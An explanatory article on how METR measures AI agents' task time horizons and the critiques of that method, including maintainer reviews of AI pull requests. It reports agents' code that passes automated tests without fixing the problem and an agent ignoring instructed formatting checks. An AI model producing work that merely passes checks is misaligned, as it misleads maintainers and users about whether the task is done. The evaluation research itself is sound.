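A model can complete some tasks that take people longer than its horizon. For example, o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page wrongly introduces the horizon as the longest task a model can do, though it then gives the correct method.

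A model can still fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who retries a failed task may therefore see it fail every time. METR also notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

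The time horizon depends on the kind of work and on whom METR timed. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen. Its contractors were new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than of somebody who knows the project.

METR's time-horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability.

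### Is human time a good ruler?

The formula assumes that a model's success rate falls along a particular curve as tasks get longer, and this assumption can greatly affect the estimated horizon. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The model's few actual failures on these short tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

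Other reasonable curves that METR tried lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are instead about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and in Moss's analysis the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones because the proposed corrections to them are large and go in opposite directions.

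A more basic assumption is that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 26 AI systems and the 228 tasks of its expanded suite. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together, from who answers what correctly. Their simpler model replaces the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, f:

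log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the AI system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. f can be curved, but it cannot decrease as tasks get longer. METR's method is equivalent to making f a straight line and giving each system its own slope.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Part of the reason may be that some tasks take people longer because there are more instructions to read, which adds little difficulty for an AI system.

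Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on task families that they had left out of the fitting. On all 12 measures of accuracy, their models predicted better than a version of METR's method that gives all systems the same slope. That version had predicted better than METR's standard one on nearly every measure. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these systems, the new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are almost the same.

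Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. After rescaling, their ability estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore track ability on these tasks well but convert it into human time less accurately. They also warn that the relationship could bend again for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

Both versions of the curve treat the human times as exact, but METR estimates that only 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. METR's rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

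*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation, allowing for tasks with few attempts and tasks that nobody completed. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowered them.

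A systematic error could matter more. If METR's contractors as a group were too fast or too slow by the typical difference between individuals, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 110-minute horizon could then be as short as 48 minutes or as long as just over four hours. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, which could cause this kind of error.

The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon changes by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks.

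Kwa and colleagues at METR applied their method to SWE-bench Verified using the reviewers' time estimates, which were much too low for the easiest fixes. This made weaker models' time horizons too short, so growth looked too fast. Horizons doubled around every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

METR's suite could have a similar problem if stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks. Their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an average contractor, and METR would underestimate the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Measured human times are also scarcest for long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

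## 2025 to early 2026: do tidier tasks inflate the time horizon?

A time horizon could mislead even if METR had timed people perfectly. METR's tasks come with full instructions and an automatic scorer, and much real work of the same length has neither. If agents do better on tidy tasks, their horizon on real work is shorter than the one on METR's chart and may also be growing more slowly. Kwa and colleagues looked for such effects by scoring their tasks for features of difficult real work, giving agents issues from one of METR's own repositories, and recalculating the horizon on SWE-bench Verified.

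### Sixteen signs of messy work

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for agents than METR's tasks. A researcher and two contractors marked which of these features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has.

| What the features concern | Features |
|---|---|
| The problem | It comes from real life and nobody has simplified it; an unusual constraint makes it much harder; the agent must gather information it could not already know |
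| Judging success | Scoring is not fully automatic; the instructions leave some of the scoring unclear; the result must meet needs that nobody has stated; the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer |
| The cost of errors | A limited resource can run out; the agent cannot easily start again; an early mistake can permanently lower the score |
| The surroundings | The environment changes by itself; it is hard to tell what caused an effect; opponents exploit weaknesses; the agent must coordinate with others, or run several processes, in real time |
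| The agent itself | It must modify itself or build itself a tool; it must permanently improve its own performance on many kinds of task |

By this measure, METR's tasks are tidy. They average 3.2 out of 16, and none scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

To separate messiness from length, they compared each task's actual success rate with the rate its length would predict. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success rates between tasks that length did not explain.

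An effect of this size can change the horizon a lot. o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes and a slope of about 0.86. If two more points of messiness cut its success on 110-minute tasks from 50% to 34%, its horizon falls to about 50 minutes. An increase of five points instead of two would reduce it to about 8 minutes. These estimates are rough because they apply an average over many models to o3 alone. The relationship also cannot stay linear, since ten more points would imply a success rate below zero.

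The 8-point estimate could be wrong in either direction. Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they thought current models would struggle with them, which probably exaggerates the penalty. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, and the calculation accounts for length first, so it may hide part of the effect of messiness. Kwa and colleagues also warn that the scores may predict less well for much older or newer models.

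Messiness is also different from realism. Only one of the 16 features concerns whether a task comes from real life. One RE-Bench problem bans division, an unusual constraint that would seem to add a point to the task's messiness score even though it makes the task more contrived.

Mess can even help a model. In one HCAST task, o1 had to find a fact in a collection of research documents. METR made a messier version with meaningless file names and random numbers as folder names, and removed the name of the report from the question. Contractors then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", but the file used the name "ARA report". o1 often searched for that exact term from the question, found nothing, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

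Kwa and colleagues also divided the tasks into a messier and a tidier half, and found no sign that progress on the messier half was much slower or had levelled off. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in each half rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

No model in METR's graph succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main finding. But that low overall success rate reflects length as well as messiness, because it covers tasks of all lengths and the messier half contains more of the long ones. Success rates on the messier tasks under an hour rose by 40 points, so the best models must have succeeded on at least 40% of them.

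The similar trends are reassuring only for the range of messiness METR tested. None of its tasks scored above 8, so the comparison can't show how quickly agents are improving at work that would score 12.

### The same fix takes a newcomer much longer

The 16 features leave out how well the worker already knows the code, which matters in most software jobs. METR tested this on a small scale with five recent issues from an internal repository, whose solutions no model could have seen in training. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so there were six tasks in total. METR did not exclude issues that would be hard to check automatically.

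Maintainers reviewed the results as they would any pull request. A change scored 1 if they could merge it as it was and 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws. It scored 0.25 if it needed small corrections before merging, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework.

Contractors attempted four of the tasks. Three took a maintainer five minutes each and took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's change still needed corrections. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

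They also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues. The agents did roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than predicted by the maintainers' times. One of the five-minute jobs was to add simple comments to ten Python files. No agent completed it in about 30 attempts, but it had also taken the contractor more than an hour and a half. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools that the project used, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble working within a larger codebase.

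A horizon measured in contractor time is therefore much shorter in maintainer time. o3's 110 minutes correspond to 22 minutes of a maintainer's work if contractors take five times as long as maintainers, and to about 6 minutes if they take 18 times as long. A company estimating how much of an experienced developer's work an agent could take over should use a horizon closer to these.

The conversion applies to work that depends on knowing the project. METR designed its own tasks to need little background, so an insider would have less of an advantage on them. METR's contractors may also be more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the recorded times shorter.

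The conversion also assumes that the ratio stays the same for longer jobs, and the four pairs of times give some reason to doubt this. In each pair, the contractor took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, which would make sense if newcomers spent more than an hour learning the project and then worked at a similar speed. If so, a 110-minute horizon would correspond to 17 to 46 minutes of a maintainer's time, and an eight-hour horizon to more than six hours. Four tasks are too few to tell whether the difference is a fixed ratio or a fixed delay, but the distinction greatly affects the converted estimate for a model with a long horizon.

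Maintainers also spent an average of 3.5 minutes reviewing each submission, which would use up much of the time an agent could save on a five-minute job. Easy fixes were usually quicker to review, however.

### SWE-bench Verified and freelance prices

Time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real repositories. That is faster than on METR's tasks, whereas we would expect slower growth if real repositories slowed AI progress. However, the faster growth probably has more to do with the benchmark's time labels than with AI.

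OpenAI's reviewers had estimated how long each task would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the codebase, and sorted the tasks into four time ranges. Kwa and colleagues converted each range into a single figure, so "under 15 minutes" became 3.9 minutes and "1 to 4 hours" became two hours. They then compared some of these figures with the times their own contractors took. Four tasks from the shortest range took a geometric mean of 33 minutes, more than eight times the assigned figure. Two tasks from the 1-to-4-hour range took between two and three hours, close to the assigned figure.

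The horizon of Claude 3 Opus was 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, a stronger model, the figures were 39 and 51 minutes, so the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues had results for only six models and timed people on six tasks, so they present the labels as a possible explanation. In any case, the 70-day figure is poor evidence that agents are improving faster on real repositories.

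SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI researchers introduced in February 2025, offers another way to measure the size of a job: its price. It consists of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs from the website Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million in total. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, o1's success was not significantly correlated with price, even though expensive jobs should usually take longer and might therefore be harder for models. METR found this surprising because the skills involved seem close to those in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, and Thomas Kwa of METR still had no explanation in January 2026.

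Price may be a poor guide to working time, because a client might pay extra for an urgent job or misjudge how much work it involves. A more serious possibility for METR is that working time doesn't reliably predict how difficult a task is for AI outside METR's own suite. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted AI success only weakly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

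A time horizon has little meaning when task length is only weakly related to whether a model fails. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half the models. On METR's own suite, doubling the length multiplies those odds by about 1.8 on average.

### A lower level or a slower trend

Tidy tasks could inflate every time horizon on METR's chart by the same factor, or they could make the horizons appear to grow faster than they do.

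Suppose that agents' time horizon starts at one hour on test tasks and doubles every six months, while their horizon on real work starts at 15 minutes. In the third column below, the gap stays at a factor of four. In the fourth, the gap doubles every year and reaches a factor of 16 after two years.

| Month | Test tasks | Real work, constant gap | Real work, growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
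| 6 | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 12 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 18 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 42 minutes |
| 24 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |

With a constant gap, the horizon on real work also doubles every six months. Agents reach 16 hours on real work in month 36, one year after they do on the tests. With the growing gap, the horizon on real work doubles once a year, and agents don't reach 16 hours until month 72.

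The general relationship is

1/D(real) = 1/D(test) − 1/D(gap)

where each D is a doubling time. In the example, 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, so the real horizon doubles every 12 months. If the gap doubled every six months, progress on the tests would bring no progress on real work.

A constant gap therefore matters most to someone deciding what to delegate to an agent today, and a growing gap to someone making a long-term forecast.

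Progress in different kinds of work shows that both patterns are possible. METR found that agents' horizons for using a computer through its screen were far shorter than their horizons for software and reasoning tasks, but grew at a similar rate, so the lag stayed close to constant at about two years. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months, so it fell further behind.

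It is harder to say which pattern holds between software tests and software jobs. The similar trends in the messier and tidier halves of METR's suite suggest a constant gap, at least for moderately messy tasks. But in its comparison of domains, METR said it did not know the size of the gap between benchmarks and real tasks, or whether the gap was growing.

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* suggests that progress may be slower on real tasks than on benchmark tasks. It draws an analogy with Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost falls at a predictable rate as production grows. Costs fall faster for some products than for others, and AI might likewise improve faster at some kinds of work. The analogy makes a growing gap plausible but isn't evidence of one. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work records from OpenAI and Google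 were falling further behind extrapolations of METR's chart.

### When the long tasks are also the messy ones

Even in a well-chosen suite, the effects of length and realism can be hard to separate. In METR's suite, few of the short tasks are very messy, and the long tasks tend to be messier. METR's curve relates success to length alone, so if messiness lowers success on the long tasks, that drop is counted as an effect of length.

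For example, imagine a suite whose one-hour tasks have a messiness score of 2 and whose eight-hour tasks score 6. If each point of messiness lowers success by 8 percentage points, the extra mess alone would lower success on the eight-hour tasks by about 32 percentage points. As models improved, their time horizons would reach the longer, messier tasks, and the measured trend would understate their progress on tasks of constant messiness. If the long tasks were tidier than the short ones, the trend would overstate that progress.

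Only 14 tasks in the original suite were rated at eight hours or more, and seven of them came from RE-Bench. On HCAST, o3 succeeded 65% of the time, not much more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 58%, but on RE-Bench o3 succeeded 40% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 4%. A large part of o3's advantage therefore came from seven machine learning problems. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) makes the similar criticism that success on the longest tasks can lengthen a model's horizon even when that success comes from luck or overfitting.

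The choice of tasks affected METR's estimates when it changed its suite in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then retested 14 models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 to 131 days. The measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR also changed the software that runs its tests, but it attributes most of the difference to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

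The models had not changed, so the faster trend was not new evidence of faster progress. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The 95% confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlap considerably. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, but METR reused its earlier results for the oldest models.

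A messier suite could have the opposite effect. If METR tested only new models on it and compared their results with old models' results on tidy tasks, progress would appear to slow down even if it had not. METR could detect this by running some models on both suites.

### Witkin's critique and Kwa's reply

Some critics think the problems go well beyond tidy tasks. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin argues that METR's chart has too many flaws for anyone to draw meaningful conclusions from it.

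One of these flaws is contamination. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks whose solutions were not public.

Witkin also objects to how METR timed people. METR found many of the contractors through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour. It gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most contractors could expect to earn more by working slowly. The contractors also knew much less about their tasks than professionals usually do. Witkin cites the internal issues, where maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, as evidence that METR's human times are inflated.

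METR's defenders often reply that such errors affect the level of the chart but not its slope. Witkin answers that the errors would vary by task. Memorised solutions help only on some tasks, and experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. The longest tasks would then be shorter than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing more slowly than its chart shows.

This is the right kind of objection, but the internal issues Witkin cites suggest the opposite. Contractors were about 14 to 19 times slower than experts on the five-minute jobs and less than six times slower on the 20-minute one. If that pattern held for longer tasks, converting to expert times would shorten the short tasks most, and horizons would appear to grow faster.

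Memorisation is a more serious threat to the slope, since newer models may have seen more of the public solutions. The agents' results on the internal issues, which had no published solutions, were consistent with their results on METR's suite. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence comes from three models and six tasks.

In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, agrees with critics that many people overstate how precise the horizons are, and that METR's tasks are cleaner and need less context than real work. He defends a narrower claim, that the chart gives a good estimate of the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks.

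Kwa's main argument is that the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13.3 doublings. If METR has overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of three relative to the shortest, correcting the error would remove 1.6 of those doublings. The doubling time would rise modestly, from 207 days to about 235.

The argument is much weaker for recent progress. If the same error arose entirely between one-hour and five-hour tasks, it would remove 1.6 of the 2.3 doublings in that range, and growth there would be about a third as fast as it looked. Kwa reports a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 because most of the long tasks have no measured human times.

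Kwa also cautions against reading horizons as forecasts about jobs. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can automate. An agent might need human help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Most projects that take people months also involve working with others, but every task in METR's suite is self-contained. It would be unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could do the job alone or would need regular feedback from a manager.

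A growing gap is more likely because, according to the note, any automatically graded task can also be used for training. The model makes many attempts, a program grades them, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Models trained this way can gain an advantage on automatically graded tests even if they have never seen the particular tasks.

The advantage may have grown if companies increased this type of training over time. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such training could explain why horizons appeared to grow faster from 2024, so some of that faster growth may be specific to work that a program can grade. Comparing the messier and tidier halves of METR's suite can't show whether it is, because programs graded the tasks in both.

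## July 2025 to March 2026: human review in place of automatic tests

To find out how much automatic grading overstates an agent's ability, METR kept the tasks but had people judge whether a project could actually use the agents' code. It did this in August 2025 and again in March 2026. The work followed a July 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced developers slower, a surprising result because agents were doing well on benchmarks at the time.

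### A trial on developers' own projects

For the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large public projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real issues they wanted to deal with and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each issue, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

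This is about as realistic as a measurement of software work gets. The issues were ones the developers wanted to fix anyway, and they knew the code. They also put their changes through the project's usual review and made the revisions that the reviewer asked for. Because the standard of quality was the project's own, the researchers could measure time instead of counting passes and failures:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

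Issues took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, an issue that would take two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers had predicted that the issues in the AI group would take slightly longer anyway, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and being idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

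The slowdown was measured with tools from February to June 2025, used by people who knew their projects very well. Becker and colleagues warn that it is weak evidence about other settings or later models. The sample is also small. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much results might differ in a repeat of the trial. If effects varied as much as they do in medical and economic trials, its plausible range would be from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows developers down.

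### Code that works but nobody can merge

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and many issues in the trial took about that long, yet it didn't save the developers any time. METR suspected that this was partly because time horizons were measured with automatic grading. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR took 18 issues from two of the projects in the trial, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The issues had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours.

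Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on each issue alone, without seeing the tests from the original human fix. It passed all of those tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then read one attempt for each of 15 issues and judged that none of them, including the four that had passed the tests, could be merged without substantial extra work.

| Fault | Passed the tests (4 changes) | Failed the tests (11 changes) |
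|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 | 7 |

The changes that passed the hidden tests had much the same faults as those that failed, except in core functionality. Four changes are too few for a precise comparison, but the tests were not designed to detect poor documentation or formatting.

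In one task, the agent had to write a function that extracts part of a text and counts an emoji as one character even when the computer stores it as several. The agent's function behaved the same as the human version and passed all 26 test cases, but it was longer, included unnecessary checks, and did not use the library's existing function for counting such characters. The agent also did not write adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that fixing the agent's work would take 15 minutes.

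METR estimated that the 15 changes would take an average of 42 minutes each to repair. The four that passed would take an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the average time the maintainers had needed to do the work themselves. Code that passed would therefore have saved a developer most of the time, but it still needed repairs. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing each change with the human one, and the projects' maintainers did not check them.

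On the tests alone, the agent did roughly as well as its time horizon would predict. METR concludes that the core programming was no harder than in its own hour-long tasks. Real repositories differ from METR's suite in many ways, but here most of the gap appeared only when people applied a higher standard to the same code.

However, the standard was unusually high, because both projects are large and mature, with strict rules for documentation, formatting and tests. Many companies would accept rougher work. METR also used a basic scaffold and only one model. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *METR Research Update*, wanted the experiment repeated with another model because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a reputation for ignoring what users wanted. For example, METR instructed the agent in the prompt to run the project's formatting checks, but 11 of the 15 changes still had formatting or type errors.

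### Four maintainers review 296 changes

In March 2026, METR researchers Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush published a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. ("PR" means pull request, and "main" is the official version of a project's code.) This time the projects' own maintainers did the reviewing, and the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the 500 issues that OpenAI's reviewers had selected as clear and fairly tested.

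Two of the four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on the testing tool pytest and one on Sphinx, which generates documentation. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks. The changes came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The human fixes for these tasks changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 for the tasks in August.

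The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change, although they could sometimes have guessed from its style. They reviewed each one on GitHub and either accepted it or requested revisions, as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks don't work on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This made the standard easier to meet than in August, when every passing change had lost marks for its tests.

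Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes to review. The projects had merged all of these fixes years earlier, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Even so, they rated the human fixes on average as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and METR attributes many of the rejections to personal judgement about the last details.

METR therefore treats 68% as the highest score anyone could expect and divides each model's approval rate by it. If maintainers approve a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. Scores on the automatic tests need no correction because all the human fixes pass them.

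After this adjustment, maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for noise in the reviews.

The 68% ceiling is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. By the usual formula for a percentage's margin of error, the true ceiling could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. A raw score of 34% would then become an adjusted score of between 42% and 62%. That range is wide for an individual model, but even with the lower ceiling, agents' adjusted scores are well below their scores on the automatic tests.

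METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. This would understate the agents' performance if the tests often rejected valid solutions, and OpenAI has warned that tests taken from pull requests can do so. METR had maintainers review 31 failing changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. Correcting for errors at that rate hardly changed the results, but the sample was small and not random.

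### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes were poor in quality, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the program, and others passed the tests without solving the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises this last group because such failures are more serious than disagreements about style.

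The reasons for rejection differed from model to model, which the resolve rate doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code didn't fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 gained little in approvals over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its changes moved from failing the tests to having only quality problems, which is progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code. GPT-5 passed the tests on about as many tasks as the recent Claude models, but the quality of its code was considerably worse.

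METR also checked whether the gap was growing. Adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is weak evidence that it was. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap grew in two of the three projects, Sphinx and pytest, but in scikit-learn maintainer scores rose faster than test scores.

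### From 50 minutes to 8

In an appendix, METR calculated time horizons from both sets of verdicts, using the time estimates that OpenAI's reviewers had made for SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | 50% horizon, automatic tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
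| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so a gap of some 25 percentage points in success rates becomes a much larger gap in horizons. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its 50-minute tasks according to the tests, but on only a quarter according to maintainers. The task length at which it succeeds half the time by the maintainers' judgment then depends on the slope of METR's curve. With a slope of 0.86, about right for o3 on METR's own tasks, the horizon falls from 50 minutes to 14. With a gentler slope of 0.6, it falls to 8 minutes.

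The exact figures deserve little weight. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified have estimated times within a narrow range, so METR had to extend the curve beyond the data to get some of these horizons. METR also checked a few of the time estimates for the easiest fixes and found them much too low. Finally, METR describes fitting the curve to the maintainers' decisions without mentioning the 68% ceiling. If METR did not adjust for it, part of the fall comes from maintainers who would also have rejected good human code.

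METR is confident that automatic tests greatly overstate the time horizon, but it is not confident that they overstate its growth. Its interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to +2 months, which is too wide to be useful.

According to The Decoder, Becker said that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, a sevenfold gap would close in about 8 to 17 months. This reasoning holds only if progress under human review is as fast as progress on tests, which the March study was too small to establish.

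### One attempt, no feedback

The comparison with the human fixes is uneven because the agents had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, while the human code had already been through review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompts could solve many of the quality problems.

The missing feedback probably explains a good part of the gap, since an agent can easily act on a comment like "you forgot the documentation". But many of the agents' changes needed more than finishing touches. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and METR recalculated the scores, counting a change as a success if it passed the tests and was rated above 80%. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, while the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

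Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 pull requests by agents on GitHub from May to July 2025. In 79% of them, a single developer reviewed and changed the code. Projects merged about 81% of the pull requests that had a single reviewer.

That is far above the approval rates in METR's study, but the figures aren't directly comparable. These developers chose which tasks to give to an agent, could repair the result themselves and often didn't need anyone else's approval. The data also stop at the merge, so they don't show how many changes someone later had to undo or fix.

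A score for the finished code would leave out the human time spent on revision. The 2025 trial counted that time. Developers could correct the AI as often as they liked before and after review, and with the tools of early 2025 they still took longer than without AI. METR suggests a future study comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished change, including review and revision.

The models in the March study are also old by now. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Some evidence suggests that a gap between benchmarks and professional standards persists. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November 2026, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But Hong did not test whether maintainers would merge code, so the result doesn't show how today's agents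 would do in METR's study.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues had concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

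Some developers refused to take part. Others took part but held back certain tasks, and between 30% and 50% of the developers admitted doing so. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the inconvenience.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten two-hour tasks. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer submits only the five tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial will show no saving.

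Measuring time had also become harder. A developer might start an agent on one issue and work on another while waiting, and it is unclear how much of that time belongs to each issue. Some developers said that the quality of their finished work, such as how much documentation or testing they included, depended on whether they could use AI, so the times were not always comparable. Some were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

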